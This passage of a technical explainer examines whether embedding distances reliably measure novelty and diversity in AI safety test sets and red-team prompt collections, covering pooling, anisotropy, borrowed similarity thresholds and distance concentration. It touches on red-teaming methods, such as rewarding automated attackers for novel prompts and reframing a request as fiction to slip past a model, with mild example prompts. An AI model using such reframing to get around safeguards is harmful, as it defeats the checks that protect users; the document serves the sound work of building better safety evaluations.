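# Do embedding distances measure novelty in safety test sets?

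## From a prompt to a novelty score

An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model called an encoder assigns to a piece of text. The encoder learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, which is why search engines use embeddings to match questions with documents. People who build test sets for AI safety also use them to measure whether a test prompt is new. If a candidate prompt's embedding is far from the embeddings of all the prompts already collected, the builder counts the candidate as novel. If the embeddings of a whole set are far apart, the builder calls the set diverse. A prompt can be new in several ways at once, so how far to trust either inference depends on which kinds of novelty affect the distance.

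### What the test sets are for

A safety test set is a collection of prompts with a scoring rule, which developers run on a model to estimate how often it behaves harmfully. A red-team set holds prompts meant to provoke such behaviour. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as probing a system with adversarial inputs to surface problems before deployment. Either people or another model can write the inputs. Developers use a guardrail dataset to train or test a guardrail model, the classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model. Public collections of harmful prompts exist, but *GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) points out that a guardrail in a real product faces attacks specific to its field, some of which look harmless anywhere else. Dataset builders therefore have to keep creating new prompts.

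Near-duplicates make such a set look larger than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that 38 of its 200 harm queries were redundant, all from a single source, so the set provides only as much evidence as 162 queries. A confidence interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. *FUSE* identified the redundant queries by measuring the overlap between runs of eight characters, without using embeddings.

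Older sets are more repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the prompts within AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Over 45% had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, against nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. HarmBench, another standard set, had 16% duplicates at that threshold, against 3.5% for its maths sample. Golchin and Wetter argue that the repetition makes models look safer than they are, since a model that refuses one request in a group gets credit for the whole group. (Repetition could also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model answers the repeated request.) They acknowledge that there is no accepted threshold for "too similar", which is why they used the maths problems for comparison.

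Gaps are harder to notice because a missing prompt does not lower any score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks their builders had defined in advance, while two looked for unforeseen risks.

Embedding distance seems to help with both problems, and builders use it in three ways. First, they report it as evidence of variety. *AutoRed* (2025), a method for generating attack prompts, reports a high average score based on cosine similarity. Second, they use it to select prompts. The pipeline of Kazemi Rad and colleagues accepts a rewritten prompt only if its embedding is sufficiently unlike the original's. Third, they reward an automated attacker for embedding distance or some other measure of difference. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*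 (2026) lists several methods that reward novelty, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) adds a diversity term to the attacker's training and checks the result by average cosine similarity.

### From text to vector

An encoder first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then turns each token into a vector that also reflects the tokens around it. A prompt of n tokens thus yields n vectors, and the encoder has to reduce them to one. This step is pooling, and the common method is to take the mean:

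embedding = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Averaging loses information, because two texts whose token vectors are spread differently around the same centre get the same embedding. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, devised a measure of this loss that runs from 0 to 1 and applied it to 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. BERT, the 2018 language model on which many encoders are built, averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, an encoder trained from BERT to compare texts, averaged 0.018. Most of the trained encoders lost less information than their starting models. One exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which rose from 0.242 to 0.313. Deng and colleagues use a smaller model from the same family, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to report the novelty of red-team prompts. The L12 result doesn't establish that the L6 model has the same weakness, but it does mean that we can't safely assume every modern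 encoder copes well with averaging.

The small model, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, also outputs 384 numbers and cuts off text after 256 word pieces, according to its Hugging Face page. Two long role-play prompts that share their first 256 pieces therefore get identical embeddings, even if they then ask for entirely different things.

Newer encoders often start from a full language model. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's final vector at an end-of-text marker instead of an average. This vector has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on model size. The encoders also accept an instruction before the text, so the same prompt can have different embeddings for different tasks.

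Pooling alone does not produce useful distances. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how alike two sentences are. Averaged BERT vectors reached a rank correlation of 54.81 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), below the 61.32 from averaging older, fixed word vectors. Training on about a million labelled sentence pairs raised the correlation to 74.89.

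Most encoders now get this training in contrastive form. The trainer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and processes them in batches. For each text, its partner is the positive example and, in the usual arrangement that *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes, the partners of all the other texts in the batch serve as negatives. The loss for one text is

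loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity to the true partner, the sum runs over the partner and the negatives, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Lowering the loss pulls partners together and pushes everything else away. A small τ makes the push fall mostly on the closest rivals. At 0.02, the value in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a negative that is 0.1 more similar than another weighs about 150 times as much in the sum.

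An encoder therefore learns what counts as "similar" from its training pairs. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained on a billion pairs, according to its model card on Hugging Face, and the first training stage of Qwen3 Embedding used about 150 million synthetic ones. Nothing in the loss refers to harm. The method also has a known weakness in narrow domains, where a batch is likely to contain similar texts that the loss pushes apart anyway. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring any negative whose similarity exceeds the true partner's by more than 0.1. Anyone who trains an encoder on red-team prompts will face this problem, because those prompts are a narrow domain.

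### Cosine and Euclidean distance

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖ between their endpoints. Standard practice is to rescale every embedding to length 1, and then the two measures carry the same information:

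‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 2(1 − cos)

Cosines of 0.95, 0.85 and 0 correspond to distances of 0.32, 0.55 and 1.41. A prompt's neighbours rank in the same order under either measure.

Averages can rank sets differently under the two measures, because the conversion from cosine to Euclidean distance is not linear. Suppose every pair in one set has a cosine of 0.5, while in another set half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of 0. The mean cosine is 0.5 in both, but the mean Euclidean distance is 1 in the first set and 0.71 in the second. A builder who switches formula can therefore make the first set look clearly more novel when the two were tied. Raw cosine values also need careful interpretation, because many encoders crowd their vectors into a few directions and give unrelated texts a cosine well above 0.

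### The nearest-neighbour score

The simplest novelty score for a prompt x, given a set S of prompts already collected, is the distance to the closest one:

novelty(x) = min d(x, y), over all y in S

A common variant averages the distances to the k closest prompts, so that one prompt that happens to be close counts for less. Either way, the score depends on both the prompt and the set. Adding prompts to S can lower the score but never raise it, so a prompt that looks novel now may be redundant once the set has grown. The formula also doesn't measure relevance to safety, so a soup recipe added to a set of hacking requests would probably get a high novelty score.

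Before the averaged version was used on prompts, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in novelty search, a method that evolves solutions by rewarding whatever differs most from earlier attempts. A walking robot, for instance, would be rewarded for falling over in a new way. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives the same formula and says the hardest part of the method is describing behaviours so that they can be compared. Novelty search measured distance between behaviours, meaning what the robot did, so two very different control programs that left it in the same spot could count as the same. When red-teaming applies the formula to prompt embeddings, it compares inputs instead of behaviours, unless the builder embeds the model's responses.

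A score's name is not a reliable guide to what it computes. Deng and colleagues describe one of their scores as each prompt's distance from its nearest neighbour in the pool. But their formula subtracts the embedding of the closest unsuccessful prompt from that of each successful attack, then averages the distances between the resulting difference vectors. If every successful attack differed from its closest failure by the same vector, the score would be zero, however far apart the attacks were.

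### Four things that can be new

A test prompt can bring a new harm (the damage it seeks), a new framing (the disguise or scenario around the request), new wording (the surface text) or a new failure (the weakness it exposes in the model). Four mild prompts are enough to distinguish these. The table compares B, C and D with A, and its last two columns show which prompts would get past two imaginary systems. One blocks any prompt containing both "fake" and "review". The other refuses direct requests for false reviews, however they are worded, but complies when the request is framed as fiction.

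| Prompt | Harm | Framing | Wording | Passes the word filter | Passes the fiction-prone model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Write a fake five-star review of my café." | – | – | – | no | no |
| B. "Invent some glowing customer praise for my coffee shop." | old | old | new | yes | no |
| C. "In my short story, a café owner posts a fake five-star review. Write the review." | old | new | partly new | no | yes |
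| D. "Write a fake one-star review of my rival's café." | new | old | nearly old | no | no |

D differs from A by only a few words, but the harm falls on a competitor's business instead of misled customers. Whether that counts as a new harm depends on the categories used, since a coarser list would group A and D together. B makes the same request as A in almost entirely different words.

The last two columns differ even though the prompts are identical. A prompt's embedding depends only on its text, but whether the prompt causes a failure also depends on the model under test. Distance between prompts can therefore at best correlate with new failures, and the correlation may hold for one model but not another.

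Researchers already separate some of these senses. Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus, two automated methods that Deng and colleagues build on, vary the risk category (roughly, the harm) independently of the attack style (roughly, the framing or wording). *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025), which is about shrinking general benchmarks, measures redundancy between two test items in two ways, by embedding similarity and by whether the items rank models alike. It uses both measures because each detects overlaps that the other misses.

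### What has to hold for the score to work

A builder who relies on embedding distance makes four successive assumptions, and the result is unreliable if any of them is false.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that the embedding space must capture the kind of diversity being measured. An early experiment by Reimers and Gurevych suggests how easily an encoder can fail to do this. They used arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, and counted two arguments as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. When the training data covered all three topics, their encoder reached a rank correlation of 74.13 with human ratings. When they trained it on two topics and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to 50.65. Recognising the same harm in a different disguise requires about as fine a distinction,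 and a tester looking for new harms is by definition working on an unseen topic.

The distance must then rank these differences in the right order. A tester who wants new harms needs D to lie further from A than B does. Training on paraphrases helps by pulling B towards A, but D may also stay close to A because it shares A's topic and most of its words. A tester who wants to find holes in a word filter needs B to lie further from A than D does. One encoder with one distance cannot satisfy both testers, so whether it is a good novelty measure depends on which kind of novelty the tester wants.

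Any summary of many distances must also preserve that order, and it can fail to do so even when the embeddings are sound. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance, the most common diversity score, did worse than several alternatives at ranking datasets whose diversity they had controlled.

The last assumption is that choosing prompts by their score finds the ones the tester wants. Reporting a score requires only the first three assumptions, but using it to select or reward prompts requires this one too. It is the most demanding because selection and reward favor extreme scores, and a prompt can be far from the rest for reasons unrelated to safety. Kazemi Rad and colleagues guard against one version of this problem. Their pipeline requires a rewritten prompt to move away from the original in embedding space, then uses a language model to check that it still belongs to the same harm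 category, since a prompt that had become harmless would easily pass the distance test. By design, the check keeps the harm fixed, so any novelty the distance requirement adds must come from framing or wording.

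## When embeddings crowd into a few directions

Many encoders put all their embeddings in one region of the space, so two unrelated prompts can have a cosine similarity of 0.5 or even 0.99 instead of near 0. This crowding is called anisotropy, whereas an isotropic encoder would use all directions equally. Crowding can arise because every embedding contains the same large component, which raises all similarities but doesn't change how pairs of prompts rank by similarity. It can also arise because one dimension has much larger and more variable values than the rest, which can also change the ranking.

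### A shared offset moves the threshold

Imagine an encoder without crowding, whose embeddings all have length 1. Two prompts with embeddings u and v have the similarity s = u·v. Now add the same vector m to every embedding, with length c and perpendicular to all the originals. The dot product of two prompts becomes s + c², and the length of each embedding becomes √(1 + c²), so

cos(u + m, v + m) = (s + c²) / (1 + c²)

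With c = 2, unrelated prompts (s = 0) score 4/5, or 0.8, so the whole range from unrelated to identical fits between 0.8 and 1. A builder who treats pairs above 0.95 as duplicates will flag every pair with an original similarity above 0.75, since (0.75 + 4)/5 = 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.85, pairs with an original similarity above 0.25 count as duplicates, although they may have little in common.

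The order of the pairs survives, because the formula rises steadily with s. In terms of cosine distance,

1 − cos = (1 − s) / (1 + c²)

so every distance shrinks by the same factor, here 5. A prompt's nearest neighbour is still its nearest neighbour, and the most novel prompt in a batch is still the most novel. The trouble is confined to absolute values. A mean pairwise cosine of 0.82 corresponds to an original mean of 0.1 on this encoder, which is a varied set, but on the encoder without the offset it would indicate heavy repetition. Scores computed from pairwise similarities, such as the Vendi Score, have the same problem.

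### An oversized dimension changes the order

Suppose instead that each embedding is a vector of length 1 plus one extra coordinate, which is +1 if the prompt ends with a full stop and −1 if it doesn't. Prompts A and B make the same request in different words and have a similarity of 0.8 on the ordinary coordinates, but only A ends with a full stop. Prompt C is unrelated to A (s = 0) and does end with one. Then

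cos(A, B) = (0.8 − 1)/2 = −0.1
cos(A, C) = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5

A's nearest neighbour is now the unrelated prompt, and B gets a high novelty score because of its punctuation, and no threshold can fix these errors.

### Three measures of crowding

The most common measure of crowding is the mean cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of embeddings. It is near 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 as the embeddings converge on one direction. An offset shared by all the embeddings raises it directly.

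The other two measures look at how the embeddings vary around their average, so a constant offset does not affect them. IsoScore, as Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, explain it, starts from the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. It then measures how far the normalised matrix is from the identity matrix, the case in which all dimensions vary equally and independently. A score near 1 means an even spread, and a score near 0 means a crowded one. The simplest measure is the share of all variance that falls in the most variable dimension:

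top share = maxᵢ Var(xᵢ) / Σⱼ Var(xⱼ)

If 768 dimensions varied equally, this would be 1/768, or 0.13%. Some researchers instead use the direction in which the embeddings vary most, which may not line up with any single coordinate.

None of these is a fixed property of an encoder, because changing the task instruction can change the geometry of the embeddings. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts under different task instructions. The IsoScore of gte-Qwen2, an encoder built from a large language model, was 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity and 0.005 with instructions for classification.

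### From the narrow cone to rogue dimensions

The crowding was known before modern encoders existed. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath found that word embeddings share a dominant average direction and a few other strong directions. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), these directions reflect how often a word occurs rather than what it means.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, then measured the average cosine similarity between random words from different sentences in three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. The average was above 0 in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it stayed at roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. Vectors that all make small angles with one another occupy a narrow cone, which became the standard image of the problem. Ethayarajh also pointed out that a similarity of 0.95 indicates near-identity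 if random pairs average 0, but if they average 0.99, the two items are less alike than the average random pair. To correct for this, Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few dimensions, which they called "rogue". Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖‖y‖), so they could calculate each dimension's contribution for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of the language model XLNet, one dimension out of 768 accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity.

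A dimension that contributes heavily to the average similarity might only add about the same amount to every pair, so Timkey and van Schijndel also deleted the top dimension and checked whether the same pairs still looked similar. In word2vec, an older set of fixed word vectors, the remaining dimensions accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the original similarities. In BERT's eleventh layer they accounted for 4.6%. The rogue dimensions were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text, so the punctuation example above is less contrived than it looks. Yet setting the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero barely changed the models' predictions, so cosine similarity was mostly measuring something that mattered little to their output.

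These experiments used the internal states of ordinary language models for individual tokens, so they do not show that an encoder trained to compare whole texts has the same fault.

Cai and colleagues (2021) complicated the single-cone picture by finding that embeddings can be spread evenly within small clusters even when they are spread unevenly across the whole space, according to the summary in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026). If prompts cluster this way, the average similarity between random pairs from the whole space will be too low a baseline for two prompts in the same cluster. For example, two unrelated requests about malware may look like near-duplicates under a similarity threshold set on general text.

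### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more radical objection. It studies linear recommender models, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Under one common form of training, the cosine between two items' vectors has no unique value.

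For example, suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all the dot products between users and items stay the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions with either version. But the item vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues chose the scaling so that every item had a cosine of 0 with every other item.

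Steck and colleagues expected similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not demonstrate them. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the freedom to rescale disappears if training keeps all vectors at length 1, as contrastive training usually does. Bouhsine's examples of models trained this way include sentence-transformers, the family that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 belongs to. Steck and colleagues also list training on cosine similarity as a remedy. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles.

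That largely answers the objection for encoders trained on cosine similarity, but the objection still applies to vectors taken from a model trained for another purpose and then normalised.

### A comparison of nineteen encoders

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which encoders this crowding affects. Parupudi tested 19 encoders, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 19 ways of comparing two vectors on seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. The labels rate similarity in three datasets, mark paraphrases in two, and mark whether one sentence implies the other in two. For each combination, Parupudi calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the labels.

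Parupudi called an encoder crowded if its top dimension held more than 1% of the variance. Nine encoders met this definition, and the other ten were classed as well-spread. The best alternative to cosine raised the correlation by an average of 0.055 on the crowded encoders, but only by 0.001 on the well-spread ones, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The alternatives that beat cosine all limit the influence of a single large coordinate. One replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, so an extremely large value counts only as the highest rank. This method alone gained 0.053, so the result does not come from picking the best-scoring of many metrics. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, gained 0.028. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine.

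Switching metrics only partly makes up for a crowded encoder. Cosine's average correlation was 0.324 on the crowded encoders and 0.602 on the well-spread ones, so the 0.055 gain from switching closes about a fifth of the gap.

The share of variance in the top dimension predicted the size of the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 encoders. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, which is an outlier. The mean cosine of random pairs predicted the gain less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69. The shared-offset arithmetic suggests this is because an offset raises the mean cosine without changing the order of pairs, and rank correlation depends only on order.

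To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten most variable directions from each encoder and scored everything again. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%, so the effect does not come from having fewer dimensions. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, so those directions evidently carried useful information there. Parupudi does not claim a clean causal proof, because removing the directions also removes anything else that lies along them.

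Training explains most of the split, with two exceptions. E5-Mistral is an embedding model fine-tuned with a cosine objective, but its top dimension holds 2.6% of the variance, and the alternative metrics help. They don't help with multilingual BERT, a plain language model whose top dimension holds 0.5%. A test-set builder should therefore measure how a model's variance is spread across dimensions instead of inferring it from how the model was trained.

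The criticism of cosine thus applies to raw language-model states and some embedding models, but much less to the fine-tuned encoders that most people use. Deng and colleagues measure the novelty of their red-team prompts with a small encoder whose embeddings are well spread, so if its distances mislead, rogue dimensions are probably not the reason. However, Parupudi tested only seven datasets of short, mostly ordinary English text, so we don't know whether these results hold for long role-play prompts.

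A controlled comparison supports this. In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) trained two Turkish language models with the same architecture and data but different training objectives. A single direction held 28.1% of the variance in one model's embeddings and 11.9% in the other's. Simple classifiers trained on the two sets of embeddings were almost equally accurate, at 78.6% and 79.2%. But ranking passages by cosine similarity to a question put the right passage in the top ten 26.3% of the time with the less crowded model and 9.9% with the other. Both sets of embeddings contained much of the information, but cosine similarity could use less of it in the crowded set. The average similarity of random pairs was nearly the same for both models, at 0.97 and 0.96, so it would hardly have revealed the difference.

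### Why a threshold does not carry over

An encoder can be safe for ranking and still unsafe for a borrowed threshold. Let b be its mean cosine for random pairs. If b comes entirely from a shared offset, then b = c²/(1 + c²), and the original similarity is

s = (cos − b) / (1 − b)

The table applies this formula to a cut-off of 0.95, using Parupudi's measurements. The last column is only approximate, especially for encoders with a large top dimension.

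| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in top dimension | A 0.95 cut-off after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% | 0.95 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% | 0.92 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.5% | 0.89 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% | below the average random pair |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | below the average random pair |

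E5-large's top dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance, tied for the lowest share in the study, and no other metric offers a usable improvement on cosine. But unrelated sentences still score about 0.7, so a 0.95 cut-off removes many more pairs than it would with MiniLM. A cosine of 0.85 has a corrected value of 0.85 for MiniLM and 0.51 for E5-large. Golchin and Wetter's duplicate rates, at cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.85, therefore depend on the encoder they used, as do the results of any filter with a fixed cut-off, including GRAID's 0.95. Their comparison with maths problems partly guards against this, because an offset common to all texts would raise the duplicate rates for both the safety data and the maths problems.

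Published baselines for mean cosine similarity can differ widely, so they can't replace measuring it directly. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites a mean cosine of about 0.99 for averaged BERT embeddings, while Parupudi measured 0.549 for BERT-base. The same work found 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model with a different architecture. At that level, useful differences between cosines begin in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

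A biomedical example shows how a bad threshold differs from a bad ordering. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee, 2026) tested three biomedical language models on ten pairs of phrases, eight related and two unrelated. One unrelated pair combined cortisol, a stress hormone, with the stock market. The target for unrelated pairs was a score below 0.35, but all three models scored them between 0.76 and 0.93. The paper concludes that no threshold could work at scale. For one model, BioBERT, a cut-off of 0.79 does sort all ten pairs correctly, because the unrelated pairs scored 0.76 and 0.77 and the related pairs scored 0.81 or more. PubMedBERT has a more serious fault. It scored cortisol and the stock market at 0.932, higher than the 0.924 it gave a related pair, DNA methylation and gene silencing. Ten pairs are far too few to choose a threshold, but they are enough to show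 that BioBERT needs a different cut-off and that PubMedBERT has an ordering error no cut-off can fix. Two rounds of contrastive training widened PubMedBERT's gap between related and unrelated pairs from 0.013 to 0.392.

Builders of red-team sets also need a baseline from their own domain. Nearly all prompts in such a set are requests, often phrased as commands, and many concern crime or violence. So two prompts with different aims probably have higher similarity than two random encyclopedia sentences. A sample of prompt pairs that people have judged unrelated would give a more suitable baseline.

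### Repairs and what they can remove

Centring subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, which removes the shared offset that caused the distortion in the worked example. This can improve cosine similarity, but the average cancels out of the difference x − y, so Euclidean distances don't change unless the builder rescales the vectors afterwards. Centring also doesn't shrink a dimension that varies too much. When Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities with human ratings of word pairs, centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

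Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. This was the most reliable correction in their tests, with consistent improvements everywhere except in BERT's early layers.

Mu and Viswanath's method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the average embedding, then deletes the directions in which the embeddings vary most. They suggested deleting about one direction per hundred dimensions, or seven for a typical model. With seven deleted, embeddings from the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with human ratings. Deleting only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number gave a significant improvement for GPT-2. A builder has no obvious way to choose the number without labelled pairs to check it against.

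Whitening is the most thorough repair. It rotates and rescales the embeddings until every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix. The method magnifies directions that originally varied very little, whether they carry meaning or noise. On a small test set it can fail completely. Take 200 prompts and an encoder with 384 dimensions. After centring, the prompts span at most 199 directions, and whitening within those directions generally places all 200 points at exactly the same distance from one another. Every prompt then has the same novelty score. To avoid this, a builder can estimate μ and Σ from a much larger collection of other texts.

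Taking the average from a fixed outside collection also keeps the cosines between existing prompts the same as the set grows. If the builder instead recalculates the average from the set each time it grows, every cosine changes, and an old prompt's novelty can rise when new prompts arrive, although adding prompts can't raise a plain nearest-neighbour score.

More isotropy is also not always better. In *CASE*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) compared sentences with respect to a stated condition, such as the colour of a dress, and subtracted the embedding of the condition. The subtraction raised isotropy in all six encoders. Agreement with human ratings improved in ten of twelve settings and stayed the same in one. In the other, which used the encoder NV-Embed-v2, the correlation fell from 22.07 to 16.98 (100 is perfect).

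Some researchers argue that anisotropy is often harmless. Kulkarni and colleagues cite two studies in which it did not hurt clustering and another in which restoring isotropy often brought no significant gain. They also trained 108 small language models and found that no geometric measure reliably predicted performance. That experiment mainly concerned the matrix that turns a model's final state into a prediction of the next word, so it provides little direct evidence about distances between prompts. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) is more relevant to those distances. In its experiments, lengthening texts by repetition crowded the embeddings mildly and did little damage to nearest-neighbour search, but joining sentences with different meanings crowded them strongly and did substantial damage.

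The directions in which embeddings vary most may be the ones a builder cares about. In Tsukagoshi and Sasano's experiments, classification instructions produced some of the least isotropic embeddings. Yet gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.34 on classification using only the first two of the 3,584 numbers in each embedding, slightly above the 75.69 that E5-large reached with all 1,024. In a prompt set that spans fraud, weapons and self-harm, the most variable directions may well separate those harms. Deleting those directions would make distances depend more on framing and wording.

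The disagreement is easier to understand if we measure related pairs as well as random ones. De la Selle (2026), in *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis*, used eight encoders to match biblical quotations and allusions in Augustine's Latin to their source verses. For each encoder, de la Selle calculated how many standard deviations the similarity of true pairs was above that of random pairs. Ranking the encoders by this margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by retrieval accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For anisotropy alone, the correlation was −0.62, and two encoders with the same random-pair average of 0.60 were at opposite ends of the accuracy ranking. A red-team builder could run the same check with a few dozen rewritten prompts and their originals. The choice of rewrites would matter, because pairs that share a harm may give very different margins from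 pairs that share a framing.

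## Whether "nearest" still means much in hundreds of dimensions

Crowding distorts distances, but perfectly spread embeddings can suffer from distance concentration. If hundreds of coordinates vary independently, the distances between points are nearly equal, so the nearest prompt is hardly nearer than any other. Whitening brings embeddings closer to this condition. Distances between real embeddings concentrate much less than they would with independent coordinates, though small differences can still be unreliable.

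### The theorem and its converse

In 1999 Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, considered a random query point and a fixed number of random data points as the number of dimensions grows. Let r be the distance from the query to a data point. Their condition concerns its relative variance:

relative variance = Var(r) / E(r)²

If this goes to zero as dimensions are added, then for any ε above zero

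P[ r_max ≤ (1 + ε) · r_min ] → 1

where r_min and r_max are the distances to the nearest and farthest points. With ε = 0.01, for example, the farthest point eventually becomes almost certain to lie at most 1% farther away than the nearest.

The proof starts by dividing every distance by the mean distance. The scaled distances have mean 1 and variance equal to the relative variance, so each converges to 1 as the relative variance goes to 0. Because the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest also converge to 1, and so does their ratio.

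Independent, identically distributed coordinates meet the condition because the squared distance is then a sum of independent terms, so its mean grows in proportion to the number of dimensions but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root. Distances can also lose contrast when coordinates are correlated. Beyer and colleagues built a dataset in which every dimension was correlated with every other, and it behaved almost like one with independent dimensions. But if each point has the same value in every coordinate, the points lie on a line and distances keep their contrast however many coordinates there are.

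The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points. With independent coordinates, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20. When the points lay on a flat plane, the contrast between farthest and nearest was the same as in two-dimensional data, even when each point had 100 coordinates.

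In 2009, Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*. If the farthest and nearest distances converge, the relative variance must go to zero. So wherever the relative variance stays above zero, near and far remain distinguishable. Their proof needs a database large enough for the mean distance to fall between the smallest and largest distances in the sample. Three prompts might all be farther away than average, but a set of several hundred will almost always be large enough.

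### The Gaussian case

Suppose that each embedding has d independent coordinates from a standard normal distribution. In any one coordinate, the squared difference between two embeddings has mean 2 and variance 8. Over d coordinates, the squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). Taking the square root roughly halves the relative spread:

sd(r) / E(r) ≈ ½ · √(8d) / 2d = 1/√(2d)

The spread is about 42% of the mean at d = 3 (the approximation gives 41%), 3.6% at d = 384 (the length of an all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedding), and 1.1% at d = 4,096. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) derives a formula for other distributions and tests it on sets of 500 simulated points with up to 10,000 dimensions. All the distributions, including skewed and sparse ones, followed nearly the same curve when their coordinates had the same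 mean and variance.

This matters for a novelty ranking because rewording a prompt moves its embedding a little. If embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with 384 dimensions, the cosines between unrelated prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√384, or about 0.051. When a builder compares a candidate with 1,000 unrelated prompts, the highest cosine is typically about 0.16 and varies between candidates with a standard deviation of only about 0.018.

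Suppose someone rewords a candidate without changing its meaning, and its embedding moves in a random direction, to a cosine of 0.95 with the old one. Its cosine with any given prompt in the set will shift by about 0.016. That is nearly as large as the differences between candidates, so a ranking by nearest-neighbour distance would depend heavily on how each candidate happened to be worded.

The identity of the nearest neighbour would be fragile too, since the best and second-best cosines would differ by only about 0.015 on average. Lopez Fune points out that two neighbours can swap places whenever a disturbance changes their scores by different amounts and the difference exceeds the gap. In the simulations, small disturbances replaced the top neighbour more often as dimensions grew. (Hubs, points that appear in many other points' neighbour lists, also became more pronounced.)

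These results come from points with independent coordinates, which Lopez Fune chose to isolate the effect of dimension. Lopez Fune acknowledges that the structure of real embeddings could reduce or increase the instability.

### Why real embeddings concentrate less

Durrant and Kabán explain how structure can prevent concentration. In the simplest version of their model, one hidden factor y influences many coordinates, and each coordinate also has its own noise:

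xᵢ = aᵢ y + noiseᵢ

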